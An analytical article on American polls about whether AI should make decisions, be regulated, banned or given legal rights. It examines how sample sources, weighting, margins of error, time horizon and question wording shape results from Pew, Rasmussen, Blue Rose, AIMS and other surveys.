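# Public opinion on empowering or controlling AI, and how time horizon and question wording change the answers

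## What do polls mean by empowering or controlling AI?

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people know about the technology, what they expect from it and how they want society to handle it. To measure support for empowering or controlling AI, pollsters ask whether AI systems should make decisions, act on their own or hold legal rights, and whether people and governments should restrain them. Polling firms, universities, news organisations and campaign groups run such surveys, mostly in the United States. The questions vary a good deal, though readers often see the results summed up in a single sentence, such as that Americans want to control AI.

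Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked two questions in the same week of June 2025 that illustrate the difficulty. It asked 5,023 adults whether AI "will ever get to a point" at which they would trust it to make important decisions for them, and 54% said it never would. It also asked about half of them how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country", and 60% said none at all. Both questions are about AI making decisions, and the resistance looks similar.

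The trust question, however, asks respondents to make a prediction about their own affairs, and the word "ever" gives it an unlimited time horizon (the period that a question asks about). The governing question asks what ought to happen to everybody and names no period. Someone could expect to let a future AI manage her pension and still believe that only people should govern. Someone else could rule out ever trusting AI with his own choices but accept a small role for it in planning the national budget. Pew's governing question also offered "a small role" as an answer, while the trust question has nothing between yes and no except "not sure".

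### Authority, freedom to act and legal rights

Empowering AI can mean giving it authority over decisions. Rasmussen Reports, an American polling firm, and the Heartland Institute, a think tank, asked likely voters under 40 whether an advanced AI system should control most public policy decisions. They also asked about letting such a system determine individuals' rights. This second question is also about giving AI authority, because the rights it mentions belong to humans.

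AI can have different degrees of authority over a decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* distinguishes three arrangements for decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures: no AI at all, AI that assists while a human makes the final call, and AI that makes the final call without supervision. A poll that offers only "AI decides" and "humans decide" has no obvious option for people who want AI to assist, so their answers depend on how they read the two choices.

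Freedom to act is different from authority. YouGov, a polling company, asked people whether they would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them with no human overseeing it. The buyer still chooses the goal, but the AI takes the steps towards it without stopping to ask. An AI can have one kind of power without much of the other. If a court had to follow a program's parole rankings, the program would have a great deal of authority but almost no freedom to do anything besides rank. A shopping agent can have little authority but still act freely within a budget that its owner may withdraw at any moment.

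Legal rights are different again, because they protect their holder without necessarily giving it power over anyone. The law can protect an animal from cruelty without letting it decide anything, and a program can approve loans without having any rights. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which had separate questions on legal rights for AI and on whether humans should make all major decisions. If a poll merged these into one question about "giving AI more power", the result wouldn't show which of the two people supported or opposed.

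### Control by whom, and over what

"Control" is the looser of the two words. In one sense it is the opposite of giving AI authority and means that humans keep the final decisions, but which decisions they keep depends on the wording. Requiring humans to make all *major* decisions leaves open who makes the minor ones, and respondents have to decide for themselves which decisions are major.

Controlling AI can also mean that the government regulates the companies that build and sell it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether the government has so far done "too little", too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The answer depends partly on what the respondent believes the government has already done. A person who wants modest rules and thinks none exist will say "too little", and so will a person who knows the existing rules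 well and wants far stricter ones. The Rutgers researchers instead asked how much regulation there should be, and gave a reason for each side: strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation. Neither question specifies what a regulation would require, so someone who wants labels on AI-written text and someone who wants a licence for every large model can give the same answer.

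Slowing or banning AI development is a stronger measure than regulating it, and these measures also vary in strength. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) treats slowing AI development and stopping it as separate preferences. The Blue Rose survey that Teslo discusses had one item about pushing a button to stop AI from advancing and another about whether superintelligent agents should exist at all. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, though polls define it in different ways.) The button would halt a better cancer-screening program, which a ban on superintelligence would still allow. Polls do not always distinguish regulation from bans either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, headlined one of its surveys with a wish for "regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI", although a legislator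 would have to choose between the two.

"Control" can also mean individuals' control over AI in their own lives. Pew Research Center offered respondents the statement "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life". Someone who agrees might be annoyed that a phone maker switched on an AI feature without asking, and a setting to turn it off might be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think-tank article based largely on polling, uses the word more broadly. It covers workers who fear that AI shifts power to their employers, business leaders who want to own the AI systems and data they depend on, and voters who worry about AI falling out of human control altogether. Of these groups, only the voters fear AI itself, while the workers fear losing control to other people.

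Because these senses are separate, a person can hold views that seem contradictory but are consistent. For example, a woman might let an AI agent haggle over the price of her car, want the government to inspect AI companies closely, and see no reason to slow research. She favours empowerment as freedom to act and control as regulation, and she may well favour the first because of the second, as people board aeroplanes partly because somebody inspects them. Her neighbour dislikes other people making choices for him, so he wants control over where AI enters his own life but opposes control as regulation. A third person might support both a ban on superintelligence and some legal protection for any AI that turned out to be able to suffer. A pollster who asked these people only whether they were for or against controlling AI would learn very little about any of them.

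Polls also differ in what they mean by "AI". Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that surveys have asked about driverless cars, chatbots, facial recognition, algorithms, robots and AI in general. Pew told its respondents that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Someone with that description in mind may be judging a quite different proposal from someone imagining a superintelligence.

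### Who answers, and how pollsters weight the answers

A poll estimates what a whole population would say from the answers of a small part of it. The most dependable starting point is a probability sample, which a pollster draws at random so that nearly every member of the population has a known chance of selection. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pew does this. Pew mails letters to randomly selected home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next to join a panel. Those who agree answer surveys regularly, most of them online and a few by telephone.

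The alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster draws respondents from the pool, often with quotas for how many men, women, younger people and so on take part. The Rutgers researchers used a non-probability sample of this general type. A market research company surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Blue Rose Research (2026) attributes earlier surveys of 6,265 and 8,559 people to "online web panels", a phrase that usually, but not always, means opt-in panels. Such samples are cheap and can be very large. Even a very large one may be unrepresentative, because the people in the pool chose to join it and nobody knows exactly how they differ from those who did not.

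Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that, of 112 studies, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments, and 43% used unadjusted online samples. Most of the surveys in the database are academic, so the shares may differ for commercial and media polls.

Nearly all serious polls then weight their answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose that adults under 30 make up 20% of a population but only 10% of a sample. Each young respondent then counts as two people, and each older respondent as about 0.89 (80/90). If 60% of the young and 40% of the rest favour some proposal, the raw result is 42% and the weighted result is 44%.

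Probability samples need weights too, because many people decline to take part. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 88% of the invited panel members responded, but the rate is 3% if it also counts everyone who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later left it. Pew adjusts for age, education, race, party, past vote and several other traits. Both Pew and the Rutgers researchers also adjust for internet use, which is sensible in a survey about AI. Weights can correct only the imbalances that a pollster has measured. If young people who answer surveys like AI more than young people who don't, giving the young respondents extra weight can make the overall result less accurate.

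The population a poll covers also matters. Pew and Annenberg survey all adults, while the Rasmussen poll covered likely voters under 40. A headline about "Americans" can be based on either group.

Readers can check such points in the topline, where a pollster gives the exact questions and the overall percentages. Press reports and essays usually paraphrase, which can turn "no role at all in governing" into "opposed to AI". A good topline also states who received each question. Pew, for example, asked only the 4,831 people who had heard of AI whether others were making too much of it, so the percentages for that question leave out everyone who had heard nothing. Annenberg's topline combines "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in one column, whereas Pew's lists "not sure" and "no answer" separately.

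### Testing the words

In a wording experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of one question to see how the wording affects the answers. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their answers can be traced to the wording. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment, described by Dreksler and colleagues, in which they varied whether a question asked which applications use "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots".

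Two common survey practices don't isolate the effect of question wording, though they resemble experiments that do. In 2025, Pew asked half its sample about AI in government and the other half about AI in jury selection. Those are different subjects, so comparing the halves doesn't measure the effect of phrasing. After 2021, Pew also dropped the words "computer programs" from the introduction to its question on concern and excitement about AI. The 2021 and 2022 surveys alone can't show whether a difference between their results came from the new wording or from a year of news about AI.

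### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure slightly, because a different draw would have contained different people. The margin of error is the range within which this chance would usually move a percentage. "Usually" means in 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The term p(1 − p) measures how divided people are, and it is largest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. Division by n reflects the steadying effect of a bigger sample. The square root converts the result into the typical size of a miss, and 1.96 widens that to cover 95% of samples. For 2,000 respondents and a 50% answer the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/2000) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points. An answer that only 10% give has a margin of about 1.3 points. To halve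 a margin, a pollster needs four times as many respondents.

The margin of error is wider when comparing two groups, because chance affects both. If a wording experiment randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000) = 0.044, or about 4.4 percentage points. A three-point gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance, but a ten-point gap almost certainly isn't.

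Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a result that leans heavily on a few respondents varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its 1,320 respondents. The margin of error therefore grows by a factor of √1.67, or about 1.29, and the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Some pollsters don't visibly adjust their margins for weighting. Fox News states a margin of 3 points for a poll of 1,002 registered voters, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives 2.2 points for 2,000 interviews, which matches the formula for a simple random sample.

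| Poll | Respondents | Simple formula (points) | Stated margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, all adults | 5,023 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Kennedy and colleagues, ages 18 to 29 | 761 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Fox News | 1,002 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The formula for a margin of error assumes random selection, so it is less reliable for an opt-in panel. The margin is valid only if quotas and weights have made the sample behave like a random one.

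None of these figures accounts for question wording, because the formula includes the share and the number of respondents but nothing about the question. If a pollster interviewed every adult in the country, there would be no sampling error, but a loaded question would still skew the results. Repeating the poll would not expose the problem, since the same wording would skew each new sample in the same direction. Kennedy and colleagues and Fox News both warn about wording alongside their stated margins, but neither quantifies its effect. The 4.4-point margin for a wording experiment helps to judge whether two particular versions really produce different answers, but it cannot identify the fairer version or predict what a third would have produced.

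Pew's two questions about AI and decisions, for example, don't establish that Americans object more to AI in government than to AI in their own affairs. The gap between 54% and 60% is larger than sampling chance would usually create, but Pew asked for a prediction in one question and a preference in the other, and offered different answer choices.

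## Do people want AI or humans to make the important decisions?

In nearly every American survey on the subject, most people want humans to keep making the important decisions. The size of that majority depends on the decision and on how the pollster describes the alternative. The clearest exception is a poll of voters under 40, in which about four in ten supported giving an AI system control of most public policy.

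### Living in a world run by AI

In the Blue Rose Research survey that Teslo published in November 2026, 68% of American adults wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

Teslo paraphrases the questions, which makes small differences between the results hard to interpret. Fewer people objected to rule by superintelligent AI than to rule by AI of an unspecified kind, even though they would have less chance of overruling a superintelligence. Some people may dislike the idea of a world run by AI but be willing to live in one. Others may have understood an AI-run future as rule by something like today's chatbots, whose mistakes they have seen. More people may also have been unsure about superintelligence.

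In Teslo, 41% of respondents either accepted living under superintelligent AI or had no view. Teslo doesn't separate these two groups, so the share who accept it is much less certain than the share who reject it. Teslo gives the unsure share for only one question, about a world without work, which 65% opposed and 20% welcomed, while 15% were unsure. If 15% were also unsure about living under superintelligent AI, about 26% would accept it, but if only 5% were unsure, 36% would.

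While 59% of respondents refused to live under superintelligent AI, fewer (45%) wanted no superintelligent AI agents at all. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% refused to live under superintelligent AI without wanting to rule out its existence. They might accept such an AI as a scientist or a doctor, provided that it doesn't govern.

In the same survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. That is 13 points more than the share who wanted no superintelligent agents, even though stopping AI now would presumably prevent superintelligence as well. Some respondents may have thought of the button as a pause. The question also had no option to slow AI down, and CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

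Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", because the survey asked about futures that AI companies describe as success. That conclusion depends on what respondents imagined. A superintelligent AI that runs the world could be a benevolent administrator or a dictator, and unless the question ruled out a dictator, a negative answer may express an ordinary fear of AI going wrong. The answers about a world without work are better evidence for Teslo's claim, because people in the industry do promote that world as a benefit, though some respondents may have pictured unemployment with no income.

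*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticizes an earlier Blue Rose Research report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), as a "Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF points to the last slide, which shows that the firm wanted to find the rhetoric about AI that most "increases support for Democrats". This is a fair reason to read the firm's questions closely, since a pollster looking for effective messages may write questions that sound like them. However, the criticism concerns a different survey, and it is not obvious how a wish to help Democrats would affect a question about whether humans should make major decisions. Other pollsters, including one that ITIF hired, have found majorities at least as large on similar questions.

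### Young voters and government by AI

The Rasmussen and Heartland poll found far more support for AI government than one would expect from the Blue Rose results, though not a majority. It surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 from October 31 to November 2, 2025. Among them, 41% supported a proposal to give an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, 49% opposed it and 10% were not sure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 34% strongly opposed and 20% strongly supportive.

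The full wording, given in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines*, may explain some of this. Before the policy question, respondents read or heard that advances in AI had led some people to suggest a more influential role for it in society, and that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of" government officials, agencies and politicians. The proposal itself included the condition "if AI continues to improve".

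The sentence about unhappy Americans reminds respondents of the problems with human government just before they compare it with AI, without a similar reminder of the problems with AI. The condition about improvement also lets them judge a better system than any they have used. On the other hand, the proposal was to "take power away from most human lawmakers", and this rather alarming wording may have reduced support. Without a wording experiment, nobody can tell how far these influences cancelled out.

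A second question with the same structure began with many Americans' dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, then proposed revising the Constitution so that an AI system could determine people's rights, including those related to speech, religion and property. Support was 36% and opposition 56%. Rasmussen Reports' press release described this as letting AI "replace the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court", but the question proposed revising the Constitution, not replacing it, and did not mention abolishing the court.

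The third question was about giving an AI system control of all the world's largest militaries, with "the express purpose of reducing the number of people ...". Respondents who supported this may have wanted AI to command armies, or may mainly have wanted fewer people to die. The pollster didn't mention that the system might fail or that somebody might seize control of it. Even so, only 35% supported the proposal and 56% opposed it, making it the least popular of the three. The stated benefit may have raised support, but the poll had no version without it for comparison.

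In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a February poll for ITIF, 79% of respondents agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of respondents also thought AI was "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

These results contradict the Rasmussen poll less than they seem to. Morning Consult asked about the reliability of AI as it is, whereas Rasmussen asked respondents to assume further improvement. Someone could reasonably think that AI is too unreliable for the battlefield today but that a much better system might one day prevent wars. The word "always" in the lethal force question makes that position harder to hold, but few people answer surveys that precisely. Morning Consult's wording also brings to mind a machine that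 kills someone by mistake, while Rasmussen's brings to mind soldiers and civilians whom a machine might save.

### Age, sample and sponsor

Age may also explain the Rasmussen results. In the poll's demographic tables, voters in their late thirties are about half as likely as those in their late twenties to support AI control of policy.

| Age | AI controls most public policy | AI determines rights | AI controls the largest militaries |
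|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 48% | 39% | 40% |
| 25 to 29 | 53% | 42% | 37% |
| 30 to 34 | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| 35 to 39 | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| All under 40 | 41% | 36% | 35% |

Each age group has 359 to 389 respondents, so the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 7 points. The 26-point difference on public policy is far too large to be due to chance. The differences on the other two questions are smaller, and voters aged 35 to 39 gave almost the same answer to all three questions.

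Including people aged 40 and over could lower support on the policy question from 41% to about 32%. This rough estimate assumes that people under 40 make up 37% of adults and that everyone older would answer as the 35-to-39 group did (0.37 × 41 + 0.63 × 27). If support keeps falling after 40, the true figure would be lower. The share of Blue Rose respondents who did not say that humans should make all major decisions was also 32%. The exact match is luck, since the Blue Rose figure includes people who were unsure, and likely voters differ from other adults, but it suggests that the two polls' results are closer than the headlines about them.

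Age does not settle the matter, because some respondents who said they were young may not have been. Pew Research Center has found that online opt-in surveys attract "bogus respondents", who rush through for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2023 study, Pew compared opt-in surveys with known facts and found that errors were nearly twice as large on average for these two groups as for the whole population. Careless answers distort results most on questions about rare attitudes, because a few of them can greatly inflate a small percentage.

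Rasmussen describes its poll as a telephone and online survey. If the online part used an opt-in panel, the problem could well apply, and several of the results are consistent with it. Support for AI control of policy was 59% among Hispanic voters and 33% among white voters. Among the 86 respondents who had not finished high school, 70% supported it, and half supported it strongly. Of those who strongly approved of President Trump's performance, 39% strongly supported AI control of policy, about twice the share in the whole sample. "Strongly approve" and "strongly support" are the first answers in their lists, so anyone who always picked the first answer would appear in both groups.

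None of this proves that the respondents were bogus. Young and Hispanic voters may really be more open to AI, and people with less schooling may have less confidence in their government. A modest number of false answers couldn't account for the whole result. If 10% of respondents were bogus and 80% of those expressed support, support among the real respondents would be (41 − 8)/90, or about 37%. If 20% were bogus, it would be about 31%. Pollsters also lack a reliable way to remove bogus respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents* (2026), Pew tested three screening methods and found that one, matching respondents to voter records, increased error because it removed valid cases.

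The sponsor matters too. The Heartland Institute was critical of AI government. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, called the results evidence of "an AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans and warned of a danger to liberty. The topline lists StoppingSocialism.com as Rasmussen's partner. A sponsor who wants to raise an alarm benefits from finding high support, and questions that begin with the failures of human institutions are likely to produce it.

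Kendal attributes the support to disillusionment, saying that young people find institutions so broken that AI could hardly be worse. The poll can't test this explanation very well, because its questions suggested the idea to respondents before they answered. Among those who strongly approved of Trump, 57% supported AI control of policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved. Conservatives were also more likely to support it than liberals, at 55% and 28%. If disillusionment with government were the main cause, one would expect more support from the president's opponents than from his admirers. Some people may admire a president because he attacks institutions, so these figures don't refute Kendal's explanation, but they do little to support it.

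In Pew's June 2025 poll, 60% of adults wanted AI to have no role at all in governing the country. Anyone who holds that view should also oppose letting AI control most policy, so if the two polls had reached similar people with neutral questions, at least 60% should have opposed the Rasmussen proposal, but only 49% did. Age probably explains some of the difference. The sentence about unhappy Americans and the quality of the sample are both plausible reasons for the rest, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

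### Human control as a priority for government

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults think the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called this goal extremely or very important. The survey has the best sample on human control. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

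The sample is good, but the question is easy to agree with, since few people would tell a pollster that human control of AI is unimportant. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they could call human control, protecting workers and technological innovation all very important without choosing between them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much convenience or economic growth people would give up for human control. The question also doesn't define human control, so one respondent may want a person to approve every loan, while another only wants to be sure somebody can switch the system off.

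AP-NORC's other results bear on Kendal's theory. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could be trusted to handle it well, and only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of it. Americans evidently have serious doubts about the humans who would be in control, but most still want human control. Distrust of politicians therefore does not usually lead to a preference for AI, at least among adults overall.

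### Trust in AI's judgement

Doubts about AI's competence are one likely reason people want humans in charge. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, 64% trusted it not much or not at all, and 13% were not sure. More people, 32%, trusted it to make unbiased decisions. Perhaps some people think of a computer as impartial but don't think it understands right and wrong.

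*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) got a similar answer with a different question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 and asked whether generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can make the right decisions without human supervision". About 22% agreed to some degree, 53% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Nineteen percent strongly disagreed, and under 3% strongly agreed.

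Many of the quarter who were neutral may have thought that it depends on the decision, which is sensible because the question doesn't name one. An AI making decisions without supervision could be choosing a photo for a birthday card or choosing a cancer treatment. Earlier in the survey, respondents had read in a description of AI that some AI technologies can work "without human supervision". That might have made the idea seem more normal, although the low level of agreement suggests that any such effect was small.

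A statement about what AI *can* do does not measure what people want it to do. Someone may believe that AI would make excellent decisions and still want judges and legislators to be human, because citizens can argue with them and vote them out. In the Wisconsin survey, about 65% agreed that a generative AI system should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, and only 11% disagreed, which fits this concern about accountability. It is unclear what respondents thought this would involve, since a program can't lose pay as a person can. Some may have meant the company that built it.

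The distinction between competence and principle matters because doubts about competence should fade as AI improves. The Blue Rose question about superintelligent AI is some evidence that competence isn't the only issue, since most respondents rejected a world run by an AI far more capable than any human official. They may have worried about such an AI's goals, wanted humans to govern even if they do it less well, or not believed the premise. A survey could separate these reasons by describing an AI that had made better decisions than human officials for many years and asking whether it should be in charge.

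### Help with tasks and the final call

When pollsters ask about specific decisions and offer a middle option, very few people choose to give AI the final say. In Rutgers's July 2026 survey, fewer than one in ten adults would leave any of five decisions, from hiring to medical priority, to an unsupervised AI. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% thought AI shouldn't be used at all. Another 34% for hiring and 26% for parole chose the middle option, in which AI assists and a human decides.

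For decisions this serious, more Americans reject AI altogether than accept it as an assistant to a human who has the final say. Unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't fully explain this, since 72% of the same respondents had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things".

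Respondents agreed much more widely about disclosure. Around three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to reveal when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements. Respondents give up nothing by supporting disclosure, and it is compatible with nearly every view about who should make decisions. Even someone who is happy for AI to rank job applicants may want to know that it has done so.

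People are more willing to let AI handle their own tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday tasks for AI agents (AI programs that can take actions to reach a user's goals). Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose the entire task in 15% of answers, "a lot" in another 26%, and no automation at all in 16%.

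| Area of life | Wanted AI to do the entire task | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25.3% | not reported |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Physical health | 10.4% | not reported |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Travel suits delegation to AI because many people find booking tedious and a mistake usually costs only money. Respondents were divided on money, with about as many wanting AI to do everything as wanting it to do nothing. Emotional support met the most resistance, understandably, since people who confide in someone often want a person to listen.

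Wheeler and colleagues also found that, of the factors they examined, trust in the AI had by far the strongest association with willingness to delegate. When trust was one point higher on a five-point scale, the desired amount of automation was about 0.47 points higher, after adjustment for the other factors. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, and those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less. The survey can't show whether experience with AI made people more willing to delegate or whether those who were already willing tried it first.

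People's views on how much human collaboration was needed had no association with delegation once the researchers accounted for the other factors. A traveller may want an agent to search for flights, compare them and fill in the forms, but still want to check the itinerary before paying. One respondent wanted the same arrangement for appointments, in which the AI would find a time but "ask for my approval before confirming".

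The study by Wheeler and colleagues is weaker evidence than the Rutgers survey that people refuse to give AI final authority. One possible answer in the Rutgers survey was to let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and hardly anyone chose it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often favoured human oversight, but participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override the AI's actions in only 8.8% of the written answers. In nearly half, they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. This doesn't show that people would give up the final say, because the question was how they wanted the AI to perform the task, and many may have assumed they could cancel. The researchers also asked only people who wanted at least some automation.

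The sample is also far from typical of the public. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and an online survey platform and required them to have used AI, and 62% of them viewed AI positively. Americans in general would probably delegate less. The differences between tasks are more informative than the overall level of delegation, because each person judged all nine areas and enthusiasm for AI would tend to raise all of their answers.

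People who hand over whole errands to an AI object to institutions using AI to make decisions about them, even though the AI acts without supervision in both cases. This may be because a traveller can stop using an agent that books the wrong hotel, while a prisoner did not choose and cannot dismiss the AI that refuses them parole.

The same concern with choice appears in Pew's June 2025 survey. Kennedy and colleagues found that most Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and most were also open to letting it help them with day-to-day tasks. Most did not support a role for AI in religion or matchmaking, but they were more open to its use in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. People can want more control over AI and still use it a lot, particularly if they did not choose to start. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required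 them to use AI.

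## Do people want AI systems to have rights or freedom of their own?

Most Americans oppose legal rights for AI. They are more sympathetic when asked about AI that can feel, and in one survey about half would legally protect such an AI from mistreatment. Far fewer would let it act free of human control.

Two polls seem to differ on how unpopular legal rights for AI are. In 2023, 38% of respondents to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, runs the survey. In November 2026, Teslo reported that 72% of Blue Rose's respondents opposed legal rights for AI. Opposition may have grown in those three years, but the polls also differ in other ways.

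### Comparing the two results

AIMS asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with statements about "robots/AIs", and the moral questions in its main survey specify that the AIs are sentient. Teslo describes the Blue Rose item only as being about "legal rights for AI", with no condition that the AI be sentient, though the actual question may have been more specific.

Another difference is that the AIMS figure measures support for rights, while the Blue Rose figure measures opposition. If 38% of AIMS respondents supported rights, as many as 62% may have opposed them, which is only 10 points below the Blue Rose figure. However, AIMS leaves out people with no opinion when it calculates agreement, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). Blue Rose seems to include them, since the three answers to its question about a world without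 work add up to 100% with the unsure included. If 15% were also unsure about legal rights, 72 of every 85 people with an opinion, or 85%, opposed them, and the gap would be 23 points.

Change over time probably explains some of this. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that support for legal rights was 31% in the newest AIMS wave, seven points lower than in 2023. Gault leaves out the word "sentient" when describing this item but says the questionnaire hasn't changed since 2021. Opposition in AIMS could therefore now be as high as 69%, which would leave 3 to 16 points unexplained.

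The condition "sentient" could account for all of that. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 765 American adults whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For AI without subjective experience, 22% agreed and 53% disagreed; for AI with it, 43% agreed and 32% disagreed. The same people rated both kinds of AI in one list, which encourages them to contrast the two, so the effect might be smaller if each person rated only one. The question was also about welfare, which is not quite the same as legal rights.

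In the 2024 AIMS wave, only 17% of respondents believed that sentient AI already existed, while 45% said it didn't and 38% were not sure. Respondents who are asked about legal rights for "AI" may therefore think of a chatbot that feels nothing, for which a right against mistreatment makes little sense.

The source of the sample can matter about as much. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other survey panels, and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. The two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain on 82% of the items. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66% in the first group and 57% in the second. Differences in sample source might produce a similar gap between the Blue Rose and AIMS results, though we don't know in which direction.

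The effects of answer options and neighbouring questions are harder to assess. AIMS lets lukewarm supporters choose "somewhat agree" and counts that as support. If Blue Rose offered only support, opposition and "unsure", some lukewarm supporters may have chosen "unsure". AIMS respondents also answer many questions about how people should treat AI, which may make them more sympathetic to it than questions about losing their jobs to it would.

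The two polls alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by randomly asking half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "sentient AI". Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, came close when they removed "sentient" from several AIMS items. But they also placed those items in a survey about safety and risk instead of one about morality, and they recruited a new sample, so a difference from the main survey could come from either the wording or the survey context.

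### Five years of AIMS

The 2023 figures come from a dataset of 3,500 respondents, with one wave of interviews in 2021 and two in 2023. The 2021 wave had 1,232 respondents, and one of the 2023 waves, a supplement on AI safety, had 1,099. The researchers recruit from commercial panels and match the sample to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They call the result nationally representative, but it is not a probability sample.

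In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, almost twice the share who supported legal rights for it. Showing respect takes little effort and requires no new law. In the same dataset, 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans.

Since then, respondents have become less sympathetic to AI and more afraid of it. In the newest wave, 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. The moral circle in the table is the set of beings whose interests people think they should consider.

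| View of sentient AI | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves respect | 75% | 63% |
| It belongs in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| There should be a global ban on developing it | 58% | 69% |
| It is a source of harm to humans | 69% | 82% |

If the 2026 wave was about as large as the earlier ones, the margin of error for these changes is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. AIMS also measures change better than a comparison of different pollsters would, because its questions stay the same. But sympathy did not decline steadily. The survey's overall measure of moral concern rose between 2021 and 2023, even as the share who agreed about respect fell from 75% to 71%. Support for the ban rose in every wave, to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

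Gault describes respondents as believing that sentient machines "will be harmful", but the items on harm in the 2023 supplement were statements that AI "may be harmful". Many people who expect AI to do more good than harm could agree with those statements. The 13-point rise is still informative because it compares answers to the same items.

Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that opinions are changing because AI "is no longer just science fiction for people". Anthis mentioned job losses, data centres and low-quality AI content. These are good reasons to dislike AI companies and their products, but they don't affect whether an AI that could suffer would deserve protection. Some respondents may not separate the two issues. Janet Pauketat, who led the project, thinks that people are reacting to sentient AIs "as if they were already here".

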